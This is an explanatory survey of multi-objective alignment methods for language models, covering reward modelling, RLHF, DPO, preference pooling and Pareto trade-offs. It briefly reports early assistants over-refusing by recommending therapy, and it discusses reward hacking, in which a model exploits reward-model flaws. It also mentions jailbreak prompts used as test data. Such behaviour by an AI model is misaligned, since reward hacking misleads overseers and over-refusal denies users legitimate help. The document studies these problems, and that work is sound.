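# Preference representation and reward balance in the multi-objective alignment of language models

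## Training a language model towards several aims

Multi-objective alignment trains a language model towards several aims at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, humour or brevity. These aims often conflict, and people differ in how much of one they would give up to get more of another. Much of the field's work therefore tries to offer users or developers a range of trade-offs to choose from.

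A single prompt can show the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) asked one model "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" under three balances of the two aims. When only helpfulness counted, the model produced a list of animals, from ducks and turkeys to moose and bear, and a remark that hunting is exciting. When the two aims counted equally, it produced a similar list with advice to check local laws and get the proper licences. When only harmlessness counted, it gave a one-line refusal. That refusal doesn't help a licensed hunter, but someone running a homework service for young children may well prefer it.

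Human judgements show the same tension. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with models that offered two responses at each turn. In some conversations the workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful response, while in others they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful one. A scoring model trained mainly on one kind of conversation did much worse than chance on the other.

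Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the way they gathered their data worsened the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in training. Some of their early assistants recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. A flat refusal scores well on red-teaming prompts and is easy to learn, and because the workers had always picked the more harmful response, the data gave little guidance on how to reply well to a harmful request. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. Scoring models trained on both datasets together also handled both, and larger models did so better. Some of the conflict therefore comes from the data and limited model capacity, and some, as with the hunting question, comes from real differences in what people want.

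### The basic training methods

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They then adjust its behaviour with one or more of the methods below.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good responses. It raises the probability of every token in those responses by minimizing the sum of −log π(next token | prompt and earlier tokens), where π is the probability that the model assigns. The formula is the same for excellent and mediocre responses, so any preference for excellent ones has to come from the choice of examples.

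A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for one aim. It usually learns from pairs of responses, A and B, in which a person preferred A, and it estimates the probability of that preference as 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a lead of two points to 88%. The estimate depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five to every score would not change it.

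In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. But a reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble those it learned from. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and used the other to check the scores. The two agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one.

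The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximizes the average of

score(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. The average of the logarithm over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, and suspected that they could have done without it.

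RLHF takes a lot of memory and computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that PPO keeps four models in memory: the model being trained, its reference copy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the expected score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids much of this computation because it needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training. Under the penalized objective above, a reward function determines the best possible language model. The reward can also be expressed in terms of that model, so human comparisons can train the language model directly. DPO widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, each measured relative to its probability under the starting model.

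Supervised fine-tuning and the standard form of DPO are offline methods because they learn from a fixed collection of responses. RLHF is online, since the model keeps generating new responses during training.

### Scores, weights and the Pareto front

When a model is trained towards M aims, each response receives a reward vector (r₁, …, r_M) with one score per aim. Preference weights (w₁, …, w_M) are non-negative numbers that sum to one and represent how much each aim matters to a user. Linear scalarization combines the scores into a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M, which any single-reward method can maximize.

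Take four models with the following average scores on a set of test prompts. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Weighted sum at (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted sum at (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and strictly better on at least one. B dominates D, but A does not, because A is less helpful than D. No model in the table dominates A, B or C, so these three make up the Pareto front. Switching from any of them to another model can improve one aim only by worsening the other. The weights determine which model on the front is selected, and no set of weights selects D. A user who cares equally about both aims gets B, and one who puts 80% of the weight on harmlessness gets A.

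The front in a published chart depends on how the models were made. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, point out that the true front is unknown in real applications, because better data, a better starting model or a better algorithm could push the front outwards. A fair comparison of two methods has to hold those things constant.

### Three ways to serve many trade-offs

The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each set of weights. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) does this by replacing the single score in the RLHF objective with the weighted sum and keeping the KL penalty. The number of runs grows quickly with the number of aims. With weights in steps of 0.1, two aims require 11 runs, three require 66 and four require 286. A coarser grid needs fewer runs, but Rame and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes in the preferences could greatly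 change the solution.

MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization) applies the same idea to DPO. It learns from comparisons on one aim and includes the scores for the other aims in the loss as a margin. It still produces one model per set of weights, but it takes less compute than MORLHF. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) needed 514 GPU hours for five sets of weights with MODPO, against 2,273 with MORLHF. However, MODPO depends on suitable comparison data. When Gu and colleagues added humour as a third aim, they had to leave MODPO out because they had no preference dataset for it.

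An approach that takes less compute trains one expert per aim and combines the experts afterwards. Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, averages their parameters. If θ₁ is the harmlessness expert and θ₂ is the expert for another aim, a user who wants 80% harmlessness gets the model 0.8θ₁ + 0.2θ₂, and changing the balance takes no further training. Because a neural network is far from linear in its parameters, the method rests on the hypothesis that on every aim the averaged model scores at least as well as the average of the experts' scores. This is plausible when all the experts start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it, but it fails for networks trained from scratch.

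Rame and colleagues tested the soup on the language model LLaMA-7B, using one reward for the completeness of a summary and another for its factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The soup scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for MORLHF. It came close to matching MORLHF with only two training runs, while MORLHF required a whole series. The best mixing proportions may differ from the user's preference weights, so Rame and colleagues suggest checking them on held-out samples.

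MOD (multi-objective decoding) combines the experts' next-token predictions without changing their parameters. On the hunting question, a harmlessness expert might give the highest score to "Sorry" as the first word, and a helpfulness expert to "Deer". MOD takes a weighted combination of the experts' scores for every candidate token, picks a token, and repeats the procedure for the next. The experts must share a vocabulary but can have different architectures. Every expert has to run at every step, so generation takes more compute as aims are added. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024), which introduced MOD, acknowledges that its analysis mostly leaves out the approximation errors of real networks, and that applying a rule for whole responses one token at a time may lower their quality.

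Both kinds of mixing produce the intermediate trade-offs through the combination rule, without training the model on them. If the rule works poorly for a given pair of aims, training does not correct it.

A preference-conditioned model takes the wanted trade-off as an input. The prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", as in the method of Lee and colleagues, or state target scores, as in the Rewards-in-Context method. One model learns many trade-offs during training, and the user changes the balance by changing the input. Lee and colleagues report 8.95 GPU hours for their model on one two-aim task, compared with 18.53 for Rewarded Soups and 101.94 for eleven MORLHF runs. They were testing their own method, but the ordering is what one would expect from the number of runs. However, a single model has to learn every trade-off and can remain poor at those that were rare in its training.

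### The datasets, and two kinds of imbalance

Experiments on these methods use a few common datasets. Bai and colleagues built HH-RLHF, which has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons across its three batches. BeaverTails, from 2023, is a human-preference dataset for safety training and the source of the hunting question. The Reddit summary data pair posts with summaries, which experimenters usually score for overall quality and for faithfulness to the post. This summary task is a weaker test of conflict between aims than it looks, because Lee and colleagues found that their two reward models scored summaries almost independently of each other, which leaves little trade-off to manage.

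Many of these experiments also take their scores from ready-made reward models. Gu and colleagues, for example, score harmlessness and helpfulness with models built on GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019. A high "harmless" score on their charts is one such model's estimate, and people might disagree with it.

Gu and colleagues argued that offline methods suffer from "inappropriate preference representations" and from training on imbalanced reward scores. On representation, they object mainly to linear scalarization, which can give the same number to two responses with very different strengths. Their method, ParetoHqD, represents a preference as a direction in the space of scores and fine-tunes on small sets of high-scoring examples.

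They use "imbalance" to mean data imbalance. When they scored the responses in HH-RLHF for harmlessness and helpfulness, most landed in the middle of the range and few scored high on both. A model that learns from the whole dataset is therefore trained mostly on mediocre combinations and rarely on the best ones. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same clustering in HH-RLHF.

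In reinforcement learning research, however, imbalance usually means scale imbalance, where rewards have different numerical ranges. Suppose that harmlessness scores run from −1 to 1, helpfulness scores run from −10 to 10, and each has a weight of 0.5. Going from the worst to the best response on harmlessness then adds 1 to the weighted sum, while doing the same on helpfulness adds 10. Training will therefore favour helpfulness, even though the user asked for an even balance. Lee and colleagues faced this problem in the step of their method that chooses which weights to train on, where the aim with numerically larger rewards would dominate. They replaced the raw scores in that step with a smoothed ranking within each batch.

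Differences in reward scale and imbalance in the data need separate fixes. Yang and colleagues rescaled every reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which deals with differences in scale, but they still had to generate extra responses because good combinations of rewards were scarce. Collecting more examples of those combinations would not put the rewards on the same scale. Offline fine-tuning is more exposed to data imbalance because it can learn only from existing responses. Reinforcement learning generates its own responses during training, but it adds up the scores at every update, so any mismatch in scale affects each update.

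## Learning one reward from judgements that disagree

Before weighing aims against each other, a developer has to decide which human judgements go into which reward model. The simplest choice is to pool the comparisons from all annotators, and sometimes for several aims, into one dataset and fit one score to it. This settles every disagreement in the dataset before anyone sets a preference weight.

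### How comparisons become scores

The previous section's formula for the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Written with a score u for each response, it is

e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)).

Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response). If the data consist of many comparisons between just two responses, A and B, and A wins a fraction p of them, then A's fitted score minus B's is ln(p / (1 − p)).

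This makes sense for a single person who judges a little inconsistently. They pick a slightly better response a little over half the time and a much better one almost always, so the frequency of their choices reflects the strength of their preference. Problems arise when the choices vary because people have different preferences.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit of utility (how much a person values a response), 40% prefer B by 5 units, and everyone always picks their favourite. A wins 60% of comparisons, so its fitted lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But A's average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, which means that B is better on average by 1.4 units. Training on the fitted score would push the model towards A, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the choices carry no trace of how strongly the 40% feel. (The sum assumes that a unit of utility is worth the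 same to everyone, as does all the work on average utility below.)

If each person instead chooses noisily, following the Bradley–Terry formula, the comparisons partly reflect how strongly people feel. The 60% then pick A only 73% of the time, the 40% almost never do, and A wins about 44% of comparisons. The fitted score now favours B, but by 0.24 rather than its true advantage of 1.4. If every preference were three times as strong, A would again win most comparisons (57%), even though B's true advantage would grow to 4.2. A pooled score's ranking can therefore be right or wrong depending on how decisively people choose, which a developer rarely knows.

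### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction they were following. In a pooled version of HH-RLHF, for instance, the input doesn't show whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harm.

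Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students in the United States with college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This change benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the money.

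Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that a reward model trained on pooled judgements ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can represent any set of scores. At the best fit, the average win rate that the scores predict for each response equals its actual win rate, apart from a small regularization term. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

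Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda ranking matches the average-utility ranking when the variation caused by hidden context is independent across responses and has the same distribution for each, with a mild condition on its shape. Ordinary inconsistency in people's judgements may come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because the topic divides people far more than most do. They also proved that no algorithm can recover the average-utility ranking in every case from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. That proof assumes people always pick the response they prefer, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to any continuous model of noisy choice.

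The Borda count also depends on which alternatives annotators see. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user value three responses at (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average value, 5. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, DPO ranks the second response above the first. At 4%, DPO ranks the first above the second, even with infinite data.

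To see how often this might happen, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treated the answer options as responses, and estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option. Changing how often the options appeared in comparisons altered the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136. Survey options are only a rough stand-in for chatbot responses.

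### How much average utility pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility pooling can lose in the worst case. It defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility, in the population where this ratio is largest. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses noisily under their own Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β, unrelated to the KL penalty, sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

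Some loss is unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. In the population behind this proof, a small minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority slightly prefers everything else. The minority is just large enough for every response to win half its comparisons, so the data cannot reveal which response is special.

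RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above (about 6.4 at β = 5), and for large β its worst-case distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. With a drift limit, the worst case grows exponentially in β. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

The exponential case requires a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting model produces. In an example with three responses, A, B and C, nearly all the comparisons include C, but the starting model almost never produces it. The fitted scores then mostly reflect how A and B fare against C. A tiny minority with a very strong preference for B can give it a higher score than A, even though A has the higher average utility. The drift limit stops training from moving the model to C, so the model moves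 to B.

Gölz and colleagues showed that Nash learning from human feedback avoids this. Without fitting scores, it trains a model to do at least as well in head-to-head comparisons as any other model within the drift limit. Its distortion matches the unavoidable minimum, regardless of the starting model or how pairs are sampled.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab from the earlier work, later defended RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, where they studied a version that clips the rewards. They traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the two distributions. In a representative setting, they found that distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the distributions. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

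This gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on responses from the model they are about to train. A developer who reuses a public dataset is learning from other models' responses and may not get that protection. The result also concerns only average utility, which can be high even when the model serves a minority badly.

### Mixed datasets and overconfident scores

Reward models also have to handle datasets that differ in their tasks and annotators. Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained a separate reward model on each of five preference datasets: summaries, answers from a web-browsing model, open-source assistant conversations, and the helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF. Each started from Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. When they tested all five on the harmlessness data, the scores of the model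 trained on it shifted in the opposite direction from those of the other four. Training on one dataset could also lower accuracy on the others.

They judged reward models by calibration as well as accuracy. A well-calibrated reward model is right about 80% of the time when its scores imply an 80% chance that people prefer one response. To calculate expected calibration error, predictions are sorted into ten bins by confidence, and the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each bin are averaged, with more weight for bins that hold more predictions. A bin with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70% has a gap of 20 points.

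Zeng and colleagues found that training on mixed preferences typically leads to high calibration error, which they attribute to "over-rewarding", or extreme scores. In their account, each learned score combines a preference shared across the datasets with a drift specific to one of them. The Bradley–Terry loss always falls when the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens, so training enlarges the drift along with the shared preference. Simple mixing also weights each dataset by its number of examples, which on the full HH-RLHF would give helpfulness about 73% of the weight and harmlessness 27%.

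Their remedy, MORE, splits each training batch by dataset and reweights the datasets' losses to minimize the push towards dataset-specific drift. It lowered calibration error in tests with reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. Better calibration was also associated with better results when they used the reward models to pick training responses for a chatbot.

In the 60/40 example, even a perfectly calibrated reward model gives A a 60% chance of winning, so it still ranks A above the response with the higher average utility. Measuring calibration error can reveal overconfidence, but not whether the pooled ranking is fair to the people whose judgements it combines.

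### Learning a distribution over scores

The alternatives to a single pooled score differ in the extra information they need. A distribution over scores needs none. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of plausible scores for each response, so that a wide range marks a response on which judgements conflict. One version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and takes the probability that A beats B to be

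Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another, the categorical version, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

They tested both on HH-RLHF without telling the models which comparisons concerned helpfulness and which concerned harm. Their measure r² is the share of the variation in scores that the text explains, so a low value suggests hidden context. For the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data but only 0.53 on the two combined, which shows that the model had detected the conflict between them.

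A developer can then rank responses cautiously, by a low percentile of their scores. Suppose a harmful but informative response has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking by the mean would favour the informative response, but its first percentile is about −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the refusal, so the cautious ranking favours the refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this method on pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into misbehaving.

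| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical distribution | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, first percentile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution alone made results slightly worse, and the improvement came from the cautious ranking. These figures describe how the reward models choose between ready-made responses, and a language model trained on the cautious scores might exploit other weaknesses. The method also cannot recover the 1 and 5 units in the earlier example from comparison data, because a 60% win rate fits many combinations of means and deviations. A developer cannot tell from a wide range of scores who disagrees or why.

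### Learning one reward per group

To recover the groups, a developer needs to know at least which judgements came from the same person. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from what it calls an impossibility result for single-reward RLHF. It proves a lower bound on the gap between the pooled model and the best model for one group, with both scored by that group's own reward. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how much more its preferences differ from a reference group's than any other group's do. The proof assumes that ε is positive and that rewards are linear in a bounded set of features. The result means that a small, distinctive group cannot get its ideal model from a pooled reward, though the pooled model might still serve it tolerably.

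The max-min method first sorts annotators into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each person to the reward model that best fits their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats. Reinforcement learning then trains one language model for everyone. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to increase that reward, which is why the objective is called max-min.

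Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating users from two groups with different tastes. The sorting put every user in the right group after four rounds. The table shows win rates against the original Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4, for one of their three pairs of groups.

| Reward | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
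| Single, groups mixed 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single, mixed 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single, mixed 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single, mixed 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The accuracy columns are stronger evidence than the win rates, which come from only 50 prompts. Once one group outnumbered the other two to one, the single reward predicted the smaller group's choices no better than chance. The max-min reward models seem to have learned from an even mix of users, so the 1:1 row is the fairest win-rate comparison. Max-min raised the second group's win rate over that row by 8 points here, but by only 2 and 3 points for the other two pairs of groups.

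Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection to max-min, which is that adding a constant to all of a group's scores changes no predicted choice but can change which group looks worst off. Suppose group 1 scores A at 2 and B at 1, while group 2 scores A at 0 and B at 3. The lowest scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so max-min picks B. Adding 5 to both of group 2's scores raises A's lowest score to 2 and leaves B's at 1, so max-min picks A. B has the higher average score in both cases.

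They proved that, under weak conditions, only ranking by a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) avoids this problem. A developer could make max-min work by fixing a zero point for each group, such as the group's reward for the starting model's response, but that choice would partly determine which group counts as worst off.

Learning the average of the groups' rewards also requires better data. In another experiment, Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A pooled reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs. A model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%, and the same change raised DPO from 67.4% to 71.7%. Shirali and colleagues also proved that, for DPO-style methods with more than three user types, any loss that reliably finds the best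 model for the average reward must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores makes use of those comparisons, but requires more training and storage.

### Learning one reward per criterion

Splitting judgements by criterion addresses a different source of conflict. Annotators must judge helpfulness, harmlessness or other qualities separately, and the developer must then combine the results, usually with a weighted sum. The r² figures from HH-RLHF suggest that the split removes a good deal of hidden context, though people can still disagree about what counts as helpful.

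Ratings for separate criteria are scarcer than simple comparisons. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains one model, SMORM, on both. SMORM has a shared network with two outputs. One gives an overall score and learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry loss. The other learns to predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity by minimizing the squared error.

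The researchers wanted to prevent reward hacking, where a language model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on a comparison dataset, Skywork80K, and an attribute dataset, HelpSteer2, then used them on prompts from a different source. Some tests used PPO, and in others they drew up to 405 responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They evaluated the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model.

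The attribute ratings helped most with joint training, which beat all the alternatives in both kinds of test. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the two reward models separately and combined their scores, the weaker attribute model made the pair worse than an ordinary single score at choosing among many responses. Using only SMORM's overall score worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores, so much of the benefit seems to come from what the shared network learns.

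Zhang and colleagues also proved that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score if the two are positively correlated and some technical conditions hold. Because the guarantee covers only the average, a response could meet it while scoring very well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness. A developer who cares about a particular criterion therefore has to check that criterion's own score.

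### When pooling is good enough

Pooling needs only one reward model and one score per response, and it works on datasets with no information about the annotators. A single shared standard may also be what a developer wants, for instance on questions of fact or safety. The Borda count's tendency to play down extreme preferences can also be a benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

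Zeng and colleagues compared reward models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones handled diverse preferences better. This fits the earlier finding of Bai and colleagues that larger models were better at learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. How much size helps depends on the source of the disagreement. A larger model can learn that a request for bomb-making instructions calls for a different standard from a request for a recipe, because the difference is visible in the prompt. But it can't learn that two people want different answers to the same prompt unless its input distinguishes them. The Borda result already assumes a reward model that can represent any set of scores, so extra capacity alone won't remove this problem.

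A developer who pools judgements can keep the other options available by storing an anonymous annotator number and the instruction with each comparison. This adds very little work during collection, and it lets the developer check later whether the pooled score predicts some annotators' choices much worse than others'.

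## What a weighted sum can and cannot express

A developer with a separate score for each aim must combine them, usually by taking a weighted sum (linear scalarization). Many papers on multi-objective alignment criticise this choice. Gu and colleagues argue that it misrepresents human preferences. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work for the view that it is inherently limited in finding balanced trade-offs, and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) repeats a textbook warning that weighted sums may miss parts of the Pareto front. The warning is correct for some problems, but it applies less to language models than these papers suggest, because a language model can randomise its responses.

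### Ties and concave fronts

Gu and colleagues first argue that very different responses can tie on a weighted sum, so a developer who selects training data by that sum may collect examples that train the model toward conflicting behaviors. Ties alone are weak evidence against weighted sums, though, because any rule that turns several scores into one number will tie some dissimilar responses. A tie is a fault only if the user prefers one of the tied responses.

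The other argument is geometric. If the Pareto front bows inwards (a concave front), a weighted sum picks only its endpoints. Suppose a model can answer the hunting question in three ways, with these invented scores for harmlessness and helpfulness:

- A, a one-line refusal: (1, 0)
- B, a list of animals with no cautions: (0, 1)
- C, a short list with advice on licences and safety: (0.4, 0.4)

Neither A nor B dominates C, because each does worse than C on one aim. But if harmlessness has weight w, the weighted sums are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so either A or B always has a higher sum than C. On a chart of the two scores, C lies below the straight line from A to B.

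Gu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a schematic front and say only that concave fronts may arise in alignment. Whether concave fronts do arise depends on what the points on the front represent.

### Why randomising removes the dent

A model that gives A half the time and B half the time has average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both aims. Once the model can randomise, C is no longer on the Pareto front of average rewards.

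The same reasoning works for any set of responses. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here it is the language model's distribution over responses. Let J(π) be the vector of average rewards under policy π. Take two policies, π₁ and π₂, and toss a biased coin before each response, using π₁ with probability α and π₂ otherwise. The average rewards are then

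α J(π₁) + (1 − α) J(π₂).

As α goes from 0 to 1, this traces the straight line between the two policies' averages. Every point on the line between any two attainable averages is therefore attainable, which means the set of attainable averages is convex.

Now take any Pareto-optimal average, J\*. No attainable average is higher than J\* on every aim, so the attainable set does not overlap with the region of points that are. Both sets are convex, and a straight line (or, with more aims, a hyperplane) can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. This line passes through J\*, and there are numbers w, not all zero, such that

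w · J ≤ w · J\* for every attainable J.

None of these numbers can be negative. The region above J\* extends without limit along every aim, so a negative number would put part of it on the wrong side of the line. When rescaled to sum to one, the numbers are preference weights under which no policy has a higher weighted sum than J\*. Every Pareto-optimal average is therefore optimal for some set of weights.

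This result is well established in reinforcement learning. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) credits Vamplew and colleagues (2009) with showing that, if policies can randomise, a set containing an optimal policy for every weighted sum is enough to build the best policy for any increasing utility function. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, with K aims, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal for any strictly increasing utility of the averages. For two aims, it is enough to choose between two such policies with a biased coin.

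Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, strictly positive weights find exactly the Pareto-optimal policies when randomising is allowed. They also confirmed that a weighted sum can miss Pareto-optimal policies when randomising is not allowed, as in the example with C. A weight of zero can let in policies that are not Pareto-optimal. With all the weight on harmlessness, for example, a refusal that scores (1, 0) ties with an equally harmless reply that scores (1, 0.3).

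A language model that always picks the most likely next token is deterministic, but it can still produce mixed averages across prompts. If it refuses five of ten similar hunting questions and answers the other five in full, it averages (0.5, 0.5) without choosing at random.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) applied the convexity argument to language models with Panacea, a preference-conditioned model that receives the weights through a small set of added parameters. They proved that Panacea can recover the whole Pareto front with weighted sums if it can represent every distribution over responses and reach the highest possible weighted sum for any set of weights. The argument still holds with the usual KL penalty, because the penalty for a mixture of two policies is never larger than the average of their penalties.

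### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximizes the average weighted sum has an exact formula:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(w · r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the starting model, w · r is the response's weighted sum, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second has its maximum, zero, when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

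The table applies the formula to the three responses, assuming that the starting model gives each of them a probability of one third.

| β | A, B, C at weights (0.5, 0.5) | A, B, C at weights (0.55, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34%, 34%, 31% | 36%, 33%, 31% |
| 0.1 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 63%, 23%, 14% |
| 0.01 | 50%, 50%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

At equal weights and β = 0.1, the model averages about 0.48 on each aim, which is better than C. It gives C some probability only because the starting model did. If the starting model produced C 90% of the time and A and B 5% each, the trained model would still produce C about 77% of the time. The claim that no weights select C therefore applies to training without a penalty. With a penalty, C can remain the most common response, though the weighted sum always lowers its probability relative to the better of A and B.

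Zhong and colleagues apply the same formula to pooled judgements. If annotators weight the aims differently and training pools their rewards, the result is the best policy for their average weights. For example, if half of them care only about harmlessness and half only about helpfulness, training uses weights of (0.5, 0.5), which none of them holds.

### Where a weighted sum still falls short

The convexity argument concerns the average over many responses, so it doesn't help when a program has to choose a single one. If a developer generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest weighted sum, C never beats both A and B. The same problem arises in selecting individual training examples. Convexity answers Gu and colleagues' objection for average rewards, which is how they define their aims, but not for the individual examples their method selects. Rather than take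 the examples with the highest weighted sum, they choose those near a preference direction. A model that learned equally from A and B could still average (0.5, 0.5), so selecting by weighted sum loses the cautious kind of answer rather than average score.

The assumption that a model can represent every distribution is also open to doubt. Zhong and colleagues consider their assumptions easy to satisfy, whereas Lee and colleagues call closure under mixing "an idealization for any single parameterization". In principle, a network can mix A and B by randomising its first word, because "Sorry" leads to a refusal and "Deer" to a list. But a network with limited capacity or a short training run may not learn the right odds for every prompt and set of weights. Its attainable averages can then have a dent, and no weighted sum reaches the outcomes inside it. Lee and colleagues therefore claim only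 that their method can approximate the supported part of the front, meaning the outcomes that are best for some weighted sum. A developer can get the missing mixtures by choosing at random between two trained models, but has to store both.

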